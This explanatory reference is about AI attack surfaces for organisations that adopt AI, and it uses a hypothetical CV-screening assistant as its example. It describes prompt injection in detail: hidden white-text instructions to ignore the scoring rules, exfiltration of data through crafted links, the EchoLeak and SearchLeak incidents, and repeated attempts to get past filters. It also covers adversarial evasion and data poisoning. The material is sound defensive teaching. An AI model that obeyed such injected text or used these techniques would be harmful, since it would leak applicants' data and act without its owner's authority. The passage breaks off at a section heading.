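# How organisations that adopt AI understand the ways it can be attacked

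## What can be attacked in an AI system, and which parts does the adopter control?

An attack on AI is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system produce wrong output, take actions its owner never authorised, or reveal data it holds. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and much of its vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It traces the weakness to the fact that a machine-learning model takes its behaviour from statistical patterns in data, so anyone who can influence the data has some influence over the behaviour.

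Organisations usually face these attacks as adopters, meaning that they use an AI system in their own work, whether they bought, configured or built it. EU law calls an adopter a deployer. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the model or product. Each controls only some parts of the finished system, so there are limits to what an adopter can protect. For instance, an adopter cannot inspect the training data of a model it rents, but it decides which of its own files the model may open.

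### The parts of a recruitment assistant

A hypothetical employer receives several hundred applications a month and uses an AI assistant to sort them. The assistant reads each CV, scores it against the job description and can email candidates to invite them or turn them down. Language models increasingly do the first pass of candidate screening, according to *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on these tools.

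The core of the system is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its developer trained it on a large body of text, called the training data. For every CV, an application assembles a prompt for the model. The prompt opens with instructions, often called the system prompt, which set the task and the scoring rules. It then includes retrieved documents, which the application fetches from the employer's files, such as the job description and notes on earlier applications. It ends with the user input, which is the recruiter's request and the CV.

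Tools turn the model's output into actions. For example, the model produces a request to send a message to a particular address, and the application sends it. A language model connected to tools is called an agent. The assistant opens the mailbox and the applicant database with credentials, the accounts and keys that determine what its requests can access. Logs record the prompts, the answers and the tool calls. The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser names three assets that make agents possible: the layer that connects the model to tools and data, the data flowing through the agent while it runs, and the identity under which it acts (Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). Adopters have some control over all three, which do not include the model.

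Who controls each part of the recruitment assistant depends on whether the employer uses a finished product, builds an application on a provider's platform, or hosts the system itself. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, a coalition under the standards body OASIS, divides responsibility for the parts in each case. The table applies that division to the assistant and adds how an outsider could get in.

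| Part | Finished product | Built on a provider's model | Own model, own hosting | How an outsider reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Provider; the adopter chooses and evaluates it | Adopter | Repeated queries; a tampered model file in a public repository |
| Training data | Provider | Provider, except for examples the adopter adds | Adopter | Web pages, public datasets or old CVs that enter the training set |
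| Instructions | Product developer; the adopter sets options | Adopter | Adopter | Text that competes with them; questions that draw them out |
| Retrieved documents | Product developer runs the retrieval; the adopter governs its own files | Shared | Adopter | Any folder, inbox or web page that strangers can write to |
| User input | Adopter | Adopter | Adopter | The CV |
| Tools | Provider builds them; the adopter configures them | Adopter selects them; the provider supplies connectors | Adopter | A model that a CV has misled; replies from candidates |
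| Credentials | Adopter grants access; the provider runs the mechanism | The same | Adopter | Ordinary theft; or use of them through the misled model |
| Logs | Provider records; the adopter sees what the product exposes | Shared | Adopter | Text from CVs, which ends up in the record |

An adopter that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers belongs in the fourth column of the table for everything except the training data, which somebody else chose. In the second column, responsibility for retrieved documents is unclear, because one CoSAI matrix assigns them to the product's developer while another makes the customer responsible for data governance and classification. CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own entry for retrieved documents on a provider's platform is "Shared". An adopter in that position has to settle in its contract who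 is accountable.

The user-input row shows that a customer can be accountable for something it only partly controls. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for user input in all three arrangements. The employer chooses which CVs go into the system and can check or clean them, but it doesn't control what applicants write in them.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, which require the least expertise and leave the customer with the fewest responsibilities. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning is sound within limits. CoSAI lists limited insight into model behaviour and training data, and dependence on the provider's safety systems, among the risks of buying ready-made products. Buying also doesn't transfer every responsibility to the supplier. Even with ordinary cloud software, the customer remains responsible for its data, its settings and who has access,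 according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*.

An adopter can also change role without noticing. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, distinguishes between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, system operators, who deploy and maintain it, and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles. An employer that adapts a rented model with its own hiring records also takes on developer duties, and ETSI adds that an operator can become a provider under the EU's AI Act if it changes a system.

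### Where a stranger gets in

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it or take something from it. In the recruitment assistant, the most exposed point is the CV, because the employer invites strangers to submit one. An applicant controls the whole file, including its fonts, colours and layers, and can add text that software extracts but a human reader never sees.

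Applicants already do this. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injected content in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ, which took part in the study. More than 90% of the injected passages held no explicit instruction, only concealed material, such as lists of skills, meant to sway the matching. These rounded figures imply that at most roughly 200 résumés contained an explicit instruction to the software.

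The trend also depends on whether one counts affected résumés or their share of all submissions. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the same study, reports that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the share dipped slightly in the latest year as total submissions grew. They deliberately did not test whether any injection changed a hiring outcome, and some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. The study therefore shows that the entry point is in use, but not how often the injections succeed.

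The other entry points are easier to overlook. If the assistant reads candidates' replies to its emails, the inbox is another entry point of the same kind. So is a shared folder of past applications, since the assistant may retrieve a CV that arrived last year. If the employer trains its own scoring model on old applications, past applicants wrote some of the training data.

### Main kinds of attack

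Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although the text's author had no authority to give one. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside content that the system processes and comes from someone who never uses the system directly. The standard example is a CV with a hidden command.

An adversarial input is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision model classified as speed limit signs. Hidden skill lists in a CV are similar to adversarial inputs because they give the model false evidence rather than instructions.

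Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a model trains on or retrieves, so that its later output is wrong or serves the attacker. Prompt injection and adversarial inputs target a system already in use, but training data is poisoned earlier, so an employer may buy a model that has already been compromised.

An attacker can steal from an AI system without planting any content, by sending it many inputs and learning from the answers. Model extraction targets the model itself, while other attacks recover training data or work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Suppose the employer's careers page showed every applicant an instant score. A competitor could submit thousands of invented CVs and use the scores to build an imitation of the scoring model. Someone else might work out that a named person's CV was in the training set, and so that this person had once applied.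 Vassilev and colleagues judge that attacks requiring only the normal user interface are the most practical. ETSI requires developers who give outside customers access to a model to control that access, for example by limiting the rate of queries. A simpler defence is for the employer not to show applicants their scores.

### Attacks with AI, and failures with no attacker

Using AI to attack some other target is different from attacking an AI system. Arup lost $25 million in Hong Kong to a video-conference scam that used deepfakes, according to a Financial Times report that CoSAI cites. The scam deceived people, so Arup would have been exposed to it even if it had no AI systems. Microsoft is right to want staff to learn about convincing fake text, voices and video, but learning to doubt a cloned voice on the telephone doesn't teach a recruiter about white text hidden in a CV. The distinction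 depends on the target, so an applicant who has a chatbot write that text is still attacking the employer's AI.

Some failures have no attacker. CoSAI describes two chatbot cases, only one of which involved an adversary. At a car dealership, a customer manipulated the chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. At an airline, a customer asked an ordinary question about bereavement fares and believed the chatbot's answer, which contradicted the airline's real policy. The airline had to pay $812.02 under a Canadian ruling.

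Such errors can do more harm in agents because agents act. The recruitment assistant could misread a scoring threshold and email rejections to the whole shortlist, even if no CV contained hostile text. An investigator who assumed an attack would waste time looking for an intruder. The cause also matters for the repair, because only an attacker will look for a way around it. Requiring a person to approve outgoing mail limits the damage in both cases, because someone sees each email before it reaches a candidate.

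### Three levels of awareness

"Awareness" of these attacks can mean very different things, so this reference uses a scale of three levels to read the evidence. At the level of recognition, people know that an attack exists. At the level of location, they know where it could enter their own systems. At the level of action, they have changed something because of it. The scale is this reference's own and does not come from a standard or survey.

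A head of HR who has read that applicants hide text in CVs has reached the level of recognition. To reach location, someone at the employer must know that the assistant also reads the reply inbox and last year's folder, and whose account it uses to send mail. The employer reaches action when it stops the assistant from sending mail without approval. The levels need not come in order. A vendor may ship the product with automatic sending switched off, which makes the employer safer even if nobody there understands the risk, but only until someone finds the setting inconvenient and changes it.

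The duties in ETSI's standard cover the same areas under different names. The standard requires organisations to keep all staff aware of AI-related threats, maintain an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and apply controls to the risks they find.

### How far ordinary security knowledge carries

Much of what security staff already know applies to AI systems. An attacker can use a stolen password to get into an AI system, as with any other system. Microsoft says that protecting the use of AI depends on the familiar practices of identity and access control, monitoring and data governance. ETSI requires that an AI system receive only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, in line with the established principle of least privilege. It also requires operators to log system and user actions.

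The same experience can mislead. Many professionals with a background in web security think prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. David C calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and that security teams should treat it as residual risk, the risk that remains after every available safeguard.

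Waiting for a patch may therefore not solve the problem. Most software flaws are defects in code that an update removes. Providers do update models, and training can lower the odds that a model obeys a stray command, but the attack exploits the same property that makes the model work. ETSI's standard requires developers to supply security patches "where possible" and says operators should recognise that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls they apply. It also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, so an update meant to help may change how an employer's assistant scores.

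Familiar controls therefore stay in place but serve a different purpose. Access control cannot keep a hostile CV away from a system meant to read CVs, but it can limit what the system is able to do after reading one. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An applicant has no right to read other people's applications or send mail in the employer's name, so the assistant should be unable to do either while an applicant's CV is in its prompt. Logging also has to cover more than sign-ins, which would show nothing unusual because the recruiter signed in as normal. A useful log records the model's full input and output and every tool call, including failed calls, because an attacker usually fails several times before succeeding.

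## How can text that an AI system reads take control of it?

The recruitment assistant's prompt begins with the employer's scoring rules and ends with text that software extracted from an applicant's file. The employer wrote most of the prompt and a stranger wrote the end, but the model receives it all as a single text.

The model predicts each token from everything before it, so the candidate's score is a continuation of that text. Developers train these models to continue a text by carrying out the instructions in it, which lets a recruiter operate one in plain English, but no step in the calculation checks who wrote an instruction.

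Suppose an applicant adds a line to their CV, in white type on a white background, asking any software that reads the file to ignore the scoring rules and recommend the candidate. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the extraction software keeps the words and discards their colour, so the model receives the line in the same form as the applicant's job history. The line makes the model more likely to recommend the candidate. It would have the same effect in black type, but the recruiter would be able to see it.

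The attack's chance of success depends heavily on the setting. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), injections against an undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time in tasks involving the chat application Slack, 19% in banking tasks and never in office-workspace tasks. An employer that tests a few hidden instructions on its assistant in one task and sees them fail therefore learns little about whether they would work in another.

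### Direct and indirect injection

Hidden text in a CV is an indirect injection because the applicant never logs in to the employer's assistant and may not know which product the employer uses. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system, as the car dealership's customer did.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats instructions typed by a user and instructions placed in a document as one problem, and for the model they are the same. For an organisation adopting AI, they differ in whose access the attacker uses. A customer who attacks a chatbot does so in their own session, which the company can limit to what customers may see. When a recruiter's assistant reads a CV, an instruction in it takes effect in the recruiter's session, with whatever access the assistant has there.

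Sometimes an authorised user delivers the attack by accident. A recruiter might copy text from a website into the chat window without noticing an instruction inside it. An instruction can also sit in a stored file until the AI system retrieves it, months after the attacker sent it.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The database receives a command with a placeholder for the user's text, and it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value. If an applicant types a command into the surname field of a web form, the database stores that text as the surname.

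A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data, which is why David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk. He describes three ways researchers are trying to impose one: detecting injection attempts, training models to put the developer's instructions ahead of anything in the data, and marking which parts of the prompt are data. He accepts that even simple tags around outside text can make an injection harder. But the tags are also text in the prompt, and the model's response to them is still a matter of probability.

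His conclusion is a forecast, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share. They support it with the record of computer vision, where altered images still fool classifiers after more than a decade of research. Neither argument proves the forecast, and a future kind of model that took instructions through a separate channel would undercut both. Steady improvement in current models does not undercut them, because it gives the adopter no guarantee.

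David C also says that SQL injection attacks on databases peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw was first described, because companies had made databases a core part of their websites before most of them dealt with it. He fears a similar wave of breaches if organisations put language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

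David C prefers the comparison to a confused deputy, a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The applicant has no access to the employer's mailbox, but the assistant does. If a line in the CV leads the model to produce a request to search the mailbox, the application runs the search under the assistant's own account, which passes every access check because it is genuine.

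Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to establish whose request they are processing. He therefore advises designers to rely less on keeping hostile text out and more on fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do.

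He also argues that the worst an injection can do is the worst the attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. An employer can use this to estimate the possible damage without knowing how the model works, by listing the assistant's tools and asking what a hostile applicant could do with each. With the applicant database, they could read or change other people's applications. With the mail account, they could reject the whole shortlist or write to anyone in the employer's name. This is an upper limit, since an injection may fail or only partly succeed, but it is a sensible basis for planning because nobody can predict which CV will work.

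### Private data, outside text and a way out

Some combinations of permissions are much worse than others. The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out, each of which is ordinary on its own. Without private data there is nothing to steal, and without untrusted content the attacker has no way to place an instruction. If the system cannot send information out, the attacker may spoil its answer but cannot collect the data. The recruitment assistant has all three, because it can read the applicant database, read CVs and send email. A hidden instruction in a CV could therefore lead it to email other candidates' details to the attacker.

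The outbound channel is the easiest to miss. Removing the assistant's email tool may not close it, because a web link can carry data too. Willison (2025) describes an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, in which the injected instructions make the model write private data into a link's address. Opening the link sends the data to the attacker's server.

The combination is a test for data theft and does not cover every harm. An assistant that reads CVs and can delete records can do damage without access to private data or a way to send data out. An applicant who wants to raise their own score needs only the CV.

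Researchers at Aim Labs found a working example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not have to click anything. Once Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal material, the email's text could cause Copilot to send the attacker data from its prompt. The researchers call this a "scope violation" because an outsider's message influenced how the assistant handled data that only insiders may read.

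Copilot follows strict permission rules, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* points out, but the flaw got around them by exploiting how Copilot interpreted text, an example of the confused deputy problem in a commercial product. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed the patch in May and the researchers published in June. For about four months, customers used a product with a serious flaw and had no public notice of it, though they could control how much data Copilot could read.

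A second Copilot flaw followed in 2026. Varonis Threat Labs chained three bugs in the product's enterprise search into an attack it named SearchLeak. One click on a crafted link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The link pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address, so The Next Web judged that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft classes the flaw as command injection in its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, and tells users they don't need to do anything because the fix is already in place. Researchers found both flaws, which shows that the attacks were possible but not whether anyone had used them to steal data.

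### A review that scored 100 agents without attacking them

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents, from coding tools to customer-service bots. According to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, 98% of them had access to private data, took in untrusted content and had an outbound channel. The review did not test any of the agents, although the headline could be read as saying that 89 of them failed a test.

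Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the method. An automated pipeline of AI tools gathered public documents on each product, such as vendor documentation, vulnerability registers and other people's security research. It then scored the product's attack surface, the damage a hijacked agent could do and the strength of its defences. People reviewed the results the pipeline flagged and approved the final set. The scores describe each product in its documented default configuration, so an employer that has tightened the settings may be better protected than the score implies.

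The 98% figure is the share of agents that have all three elements of the dangerous combination, however well the vendor defends them. This is useful to buyers because it means they need to ask the question about almost any agent on the market. But it does not support the claim by Adversa AI, the security company that publishes the review, that 98% of the agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". The 100 agents were also chosen to cover ten product classes, so the percentage may not hold for the whole market.

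The 11% figure covers only agents with both a broad attack surface and strong defences. Another 33% had strong defences and a narrower attack surface, so 44% counted as well defended. At most two of the 100 agents lacked the dangerous combination, so at least 31 of the 33 narrower agents had it too. An agent needs only 7 of the 15 available points for its defences to count as strong. But the method gives little credit for controls that outsiders cannot verify, and 83% of the claimed defences had no public evidence behind them, so some products may be better protected than their scores suggest.

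A buyer should be most careful with the single overall score. If A is the attack surface, B the possible damage and D the defences, the formula is:

Score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is meant to be better, but the score also rises with B, the damage a hijacked agent could do. An agent with the maximum attack surface and damage, 10 for each, and no defences scores 3.3, which the scale labels "high risk". A narrow agent with A = 2, B = 2 and D = 6 scores 1.9, which the scale labels "critical risk". The score is intended to show how well an agent's power and protection match, so a purchaser who reads it as a safety ranking could choose the more dangerous product.

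### How practitioners rank the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first in the August 2026 edition, for the third year running. Disclosure of sensitive information ranks second. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, ranks third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking.

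The ranking mainly reflects expert opinion. Cyber Security News reports that the project gave a weight of about 75% to practitioners' votes and about 25% to data on 7,714 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, was among the most frequent problems in the incident data but ranks only seventh.

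OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims had not recognised the attacks. Victims of an attack like EchoLeak, which requires no action from them, have little reason to suspect anything. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, and the ranking is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed.

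### The arithmetic of filters

Many products offer to catch injections before they reach the model, but an attacker can get past an imperfect filter by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts (p = 0.01), that probability is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. If the filter let through only one attempt in 1,000, an attacker would reach the same 63% after 1,000 attempts.

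Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Submitting the same file twice will often produce the same result, so repeating an attempt unchanged helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. An attacker who changes the text after each failure can do better than predicted.

How well the 99% filter protects an employer depends on who is attacking. The study of résumés by Zhang and colleagues implies that at most about one in 1,000 contained an explicit hidden instruction. At that rate, an employer with 300 applications a month would receive fewer than four in a year, and the filter would have about a 96% chance of stopping all of them. That is worthwhile protection against casual attempts, but the filter gives much less protection against someone who submits 100 variants under invented names.

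Blocking known phrases is an even weaker defence, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how much their product reduces it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recently published defences by adapting their methods to each one.

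Filters also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injection attacks, includes a test of the filter PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, a drop of more than a third. The benchmark's newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the filtered agent, more often than the fixed attacks had without the filter.

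### Designs that limit what an injection can do

The alternative is to assume that some injection will get through and to design the system to limit what it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a strict version of this principle, in which untrusted input that an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads applies the same idea to permissions.

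In the recruitment assistant, the model call that reads a CV would have no credentials for the mailbox or the database and could return only a score. A separate component that never receives the CV's text would send the email. The restriction has to last as long as the text remains in the prompt. If a recruiter asks about one candidate and then asks the assistant to write to another in the same conversation, the first candidate's CV may still be in the prompt when the assistant writes the message. Starting a new conversation for each candidate prevents this.

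Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build agents that limit the effect of untrusted text. For each one, the table lists what an attacker can still do and what the adopter gives up.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the adopter gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger the wrong action on the list | Any request the designers did not foresee |
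| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside content | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email | Plans that adjust to what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools processes each document and returns a restricted result, such as a number | Falsify the result for its own document | Answers that do not fit the set format |
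| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads that text and has no tools | Make the second model return false values | Simplicity, since someone must define how the two exchange results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools and the reading models | Alter the data that passes through the program | Tasks that nobody can write out as a program beforehand |
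| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Answers that take account of the request's details |

One case study is a résumé-screening assistant. The simplest design puts all the résumés into one prompt, so a hidden line in one résumé can affect how all the others are ranked. This design also becomes unreliable beyond a few dozen résumés, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

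A safer version ranks résumés by how closely they match the job requirements, without a language model reading the raw text. This prevents one applicant from discrediting another. But if the employer then asks a model to summarise the best matches, those résumés enter the prompt and the injection risk returns. An applicant can try to be among the best matches because the public job advertisement shows what to match.

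The map-reduce version gives each résumé to an isolated model that returns fixed items, such as years of experience, or a score against set criteria. Ordinary software then sorts the results. For summaries, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a privileged model write a template with blanks, which isolated models fill in from the individual résumés. A hostile résumé can still make the model that reads it overstate the candidate's years of experience. A recruiter could catch this more easily if the system had to show the passage behind each value.

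With these designs, an injection becomes more like an exaggerated CV. Applicants can still misrepresent themselves, but they can't affect other candidates or use the employer's tools. The designs do little about hidden material that contains no instruction, such as skill lists, which made up most of what Zhang and colleagues found. These lists are meant to influence ranking by similarity. To catch them, an employer would need a different check, such as comparing the extracted text with what a person sees on the page.

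### CaMeL and the meaning of "secure"

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute design. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to invite the three best candidates to interview. A model that sees only this request writes a short program that gets a score for each CV, selects the top three, looks up their contact details and sends the standard invitation. When the program runs, it calls a second model, which has no tools, to interpret each CV. Text in a CV can change the score that the second model returns, but it cannot add a step that copies the database, because the program was complete before the second model read any CV.

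The program also makes the path of each piece of data visible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this could make human approval, a common safeguard for sensitive actions, more effective. They warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions. A reviewer who can see that part of an outgoing email came from a stranger's CV has more reason to read the email carefully.

Even a well-designed assistant reveals something without an attack. A candidate who receives an invitation, for example, learns that his score was high enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that defines the acceptable level of disclosure. The agent counts as secure if an attacker using injection can distinguish only those values of the private data that he could already distinguish with the reference agent. An applicant who learns only his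 own result has gained nothing from injection. But if a hidden line lets him discover whether another candidate scored 60 or 80, and the reference agent would not have revealed this, the assistant fails. An adopter can ask a supplier what a hostile sender could learn that an ordinary sender could not.

### The cost in usefulness

The designs are least suited to tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. A candidate might reply that she can't attend on Tuesday and would prefer Thursday. A helpful assistant would check the calendar and move the interview, but that would let a stranger's email change the employer's records. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot support such tasks. The employer can have a recruiter confirm the change, which gives up some of the automation, or let the assistant take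 one narrow action, such as moving an existing interview to a free slot.

In the survey, 33 of the 41 defences also need extra computation. Eight require changes to the structure of the prompt, and four require a different model. A company that buys a finished product usually controls neither the prompt nor the model, so it can only ask the supplier which defences the product includes.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested one defence, Progent, which generates a policy for each task and updates it as the agent calls its tools. Progent kept the average success rate of attacks to 4.2%, and to 2.6% for attacks adapted to it, so it withstood that particular attempt to get around it. But the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the office workspace. The agent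 also needed about 15 times as many model calls. These results come from one fairly weak model, which failed about half the tasks even without the defence, so a stronger model's completion rate might fall less.

One easy precaution is to specify tasks fully. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. Each group had few cases, but the same pattern held broadly across the other applications tested. A recruiter who asks for a score on five named criteria leaves less room for a hidden instruction than one who tells the assistant to deal with the new job applications.

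For some uses the remaining risk will be too high, and David C says these may not be good uses of a language model. The decision can differ between functions of the same product. An employer might accept that applicants will occasionally inflate their own scores, since a recruiter will interview them, but still refuse to let the assistant send rejections, because a wrongly rejected candidate may never find out why.

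## How can altered inputs or planted data make a model wrong?

An attacker can try to make a model produce wrong results without taking control of it, as the hidden skill lists in CVs suggest. The attacker can alter the input the model evaluates, which the security literature calls evasion, or plant false material in the data the model learns from or looks up.

Both methods work on language models and on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud". An adopter may run a classifier without knowing it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that machine learning is now built into tools that show no outward sign of it.

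### How small changes add up

A model receives its input as a list of numbers, called features. For an image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels. For a loan application, they might be income, account age and hundreds of ratios from payment records. To make an adversarial input, the attacker must get a different decision without moving any feature by more than a small amount e. If f(x) is the model's decision on an input x, he looks for a list of changes d such that:

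f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i

The limit e puts a number on "slightly". It should be small enough that a careful person would give both versions the same answer.

A simple linear model shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a lender's model has 1,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. Some of the weights are 0.05 and the rest are −0.05. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns the score into a probability, and the lender approves any application above 50%. One application scores 0.5, which gives 62%, so the lender approves it.

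Now let e = 0.02, so no feature may move by more than 2% of its range. The attacker lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each feature with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, to −0.5. The probability drops to 38% and the lender refuses the application. A fraudster would do the reverse and turn a refusal at 38% into an approval at 62%.

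Random errors of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of them cancel out. If each feature moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically change by about 0.03, and the probability would stay between 61% and 63%. A model can therefore pass every test on messy data and still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. Changing each feature by up to e can move the score by e × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of features. The more features a model has, the smaller the change to each one needs to be to move the score by a given amount.

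For an adopter, n should count only the features that an outsider can set. A loan applicant, for example, can't rewrite his credit record. If he controls 50 of the 1,000 features, changing each by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.05, and 62% becomes 61%. To move the score by 1.0, he would have to change each of the 50 by 0.4, or 40% of its range, which is much easier to notice.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their method calculates which direction of change in each feature increases the model's error, then moves every feature by e in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. A model's high confidence therefore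 doesn't show that its input is unaltered.

Researchers have since proposed other explanations, such as the shape of the boundary between a model's categories, or the model's reliance on patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists several. An adopter doesn't need to know which is right, because the weakness exists under all of them.

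### What the attacker can change

The definition suits digital images best, because a person may look at the same picture as the model. In an ordinary image, a change of e = 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps, which few people would notice.

An attacker who alters a physical object can't set individual pixels in the camera's image. The camera records the object from different distances and angles and in different light, so tiny changes disappear. The attacker needs a larger change that works from most views, such as a sticker on a road sign. People may see the sticker but have little reason to think it matters.

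Words cannot be changed by a small percentage as pixel values can, so an attacker who alters a document has to swap characters or words, or add material, without losing the meaning he wants a human reader to get. Nasr and colleagues note that early attacks could fool a model that rates the mood of a text by adding or removing spaces, while recent language models withstand such simple changes. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compared attacks on a digit classifier with mild changes to the text that a spam filter reads. It concluded that resistance differs between kinds of input and that a model's accuracy on normal data does not show how resistant it is. An adopter therefore has to test each classifier's resistance on the kind of input it handles.

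With malware, there may be no human judge. A malicious file only has to run, and most file formats contain comments or descriptive fields that an attacker can rewrite without affecting the program. A file with 1,000 altered bytes can be as harmful as one with ten, so a limit on the size of the change means little.

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can send it inputs and adjust them based on its answers, which is easier when the system returns an exact score than when it returns only yes or no. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, find an input that fools the substitute, and try it on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, even when their designs differ.

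### Which adopters are exposed

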